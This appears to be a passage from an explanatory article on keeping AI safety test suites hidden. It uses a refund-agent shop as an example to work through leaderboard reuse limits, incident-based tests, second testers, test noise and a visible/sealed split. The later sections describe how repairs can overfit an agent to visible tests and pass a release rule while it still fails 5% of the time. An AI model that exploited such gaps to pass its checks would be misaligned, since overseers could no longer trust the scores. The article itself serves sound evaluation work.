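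But the guarantee is weak for a small safety suite. With 50 submissions, a five-point step and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees that the reported score is within about 15 points of the true score if there are 10,000 tests, but only within about 73 points if there are 200. These are worst cases, and typical errors would be far smaller. The step size is a bigger practical problem, because a five-point step can't separate an agent that fails 5% of the time from one that never fails. Blum and Hardt have a version with no fixed step that releases any statistically significant improvement, which would suit low failure rates better.

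The Ladder also reports only the best score so far. If the shop's latest repair makes its agent worse, the vendor will repeat the earlier score. That is fine in a competition, where the best entry counts, but a shop about to release its latest version needs that version's score.

Finally, the guarantee assumes one account per entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If a thousand deployers shared all their scores, the suite might need to be up to a thousand times as large. No AI safety vendor seems to use the Ladder yet.

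### Incidents and a second tester

A deployer can draw tests from what has gone wrong with its own customers, a source that no vendor can publish. Anthropic did this with its coding agent, Claude Code. It began with feedback from employees and outside users and added tests later, first for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and then for harder ones such as over-engineered code.

Tools don't always encourage this. In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026), who teaches a course on testing AI products, tried an Anthropic plugin with one command that builds tests and another that improves an application against them. Given conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant, the plugin proposed several possible failures, recommended one, and asked which to turn into a test. Nobody had read the conversations yet, so the users couldn't tell whether the recommended failure was a real problem.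 Husain advises reading the data first.

Tests built from real incidents are realistic, but there are usually few of them, someone has to read the conversations and remove personal details, and they don't include fraud that nobody noticed. An incident that happens after the team has finished its repairs makes a good held-out test, because it can't have influenced those repairs.

A second tester can cover what the vendor misses only if it works differently, because two similar vendors will miss many of the same attacks. Anthropic works with several outside evaluators with different specialities, including METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and said in October 2026 that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. For the refund shop, a few days of a retired fraud investigator's time would probably add more than another scanner.

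Two testers can get different results because they use different tools. OpenAI points out that software which remembers earlier steps and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes in a simpler set-up. If an investigator can keep a conversation going for an hour and a scanner stops after six turns, the investigator's higher success rate may come from longer conversations rather than better attacks. Having both run a few of the same attacks would help show which explains the difference.

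### Errors, noise and failures nobody can see

Hidden tests are hard to check for mistakes. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and a buyer can't judge whether tests are sound without reading them. If 5% of a vendor's hidden tests wrongly treat a legitimate refund as a failure, a perfect agent will still fail 5% of them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability.

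This objection is strong against keeping tests secret forever, but weaker against keeping them secret until after use. If 5% of tests were faulty, a vendor that retired and published 100 randomly chosen tests a year would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one faulty test. Gray Swan accepts error reports and publishes a log of changes, which helps with mistakes that are visible in the scores. The shop can also use mutation testing on a hidden suite by submitting a copy of its agent with a planted fault.

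Drawing test tasks at random makes scores noisy. If an agent fails 5% of 1,000 tasks, its score on a random 20 of them has a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and on a random 200 about 1.4 points. A company that compares last month's score on one draw with this month's on another could easily mistake luck for progress. It should run the old and new versions of its agent on the same draw, so that an unusually hard set affects both.

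Deployers' main objection to hidden tests will be that they can't fix a failure they can't see. A vendor could name the category of the failed test, such as delivery notes, without showing the test, and the deployer could then write its own tests for that category. But if a hidden test gets the agent to pay out $5,000, the vendor should hand over the whole conversation, even though the test will no longer be hidden. Vendors therefore need to budget for replacement tests from the start.

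### A split for the refund shop

According to Anthropic, safety evaluations help developers decide both whether a model is ready to deploy and what to work on next. The shop needs different tests for these two purposes. Suppose it collects 1,000 tests: 600 from its vendor's generator, 250 from a second generator that uses another company's model, 100 from the fraud investigator and 50 from its own incidents. They include awkward but honest requests as well as attacks. The shop shows the team 400 of the tests and seals the other 600.

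The sealed tests should be chosen at random within each source, so that the visible and sealed sets are equally hard, and variations of one scenario should stay in the same set. If four near-copies of a test were visible and the fifth sealed, the sealed score would be misleadingly high. Someone outside the team holds the sealed set, runs it in a copy of the payment system and keeps the logs.

If 600 of the 1,000 tests are sealed, the team will miss some failures that it could have fixed. A type of failure that affects one request in a thousand has a 67% chance of not appearing in the 400 visible tests, compared with 37% if the team could see all 1,000.

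The shop sets its release rule in advance. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 2% of tests like these, it can allow at most six failures among the 600. It then runs the agent on both sets before and after the repairs and shows the team only the results from the visible set.

| Source | Visible tests | Failures before and after | Sealed tests | Failures before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
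| Vendor's generator | 240 | 24, then 0 | 360 | 36, then 14 |
| Second generator | 100 | 10, then 0 | 150 | 15, then 9 |
| Fraud investigator | 40 | 4, then 0 | 60 | 6, then 5 |
| Past incidents | 20 | 2, then 0 | 30 | 3, then 2 |
| Total | 400 | 40, then 0 | 600 | 60, then 30 |

Both sets began with a 10% failure rate, so they seem equally hard. After the repairs, the visible set's failure rate is zero and the sealed set's is 5%. The repairs removed only about half of the failures the team could not see, so g, the share of underlying failures removed, is about 0.5. With 60 sealed failures to start from, the plausible range for g is roughly 0.37 to 0.63.

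The repairs worked best on the vendor's tests and fixed only two of the nine failures on the sealed tests drawn from the investigator and past incidents. Nine failures are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that the team has partly fitted the agent to the generators' style. The shop should also check how serious each of the 30 failures is, because one payment of $5,000 matters more than ten of $101.

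Thirty failures is far more than six, so the shop doesn't release the agent. If the shop showed the team those 30 tests and replaced only them, the suite would still contain the 570 tests that the agent has already passed. Without further repairs, the agent would probably fail only one or two of the new tests, and would pass the release rule while still failing 5% of the time.

The shop can avoid this by opening all 600 tests to the team and sealing a new set. Or it can tell the team only that the agent failed, and reuse the same sealed set. If it allows up to three attempts this way, the chance of releasing an agent whose true failure rate is 2% or more is at most 15%, up from 5% for a single attempt. The shop may prefer this added risk to writing another 600 tests.
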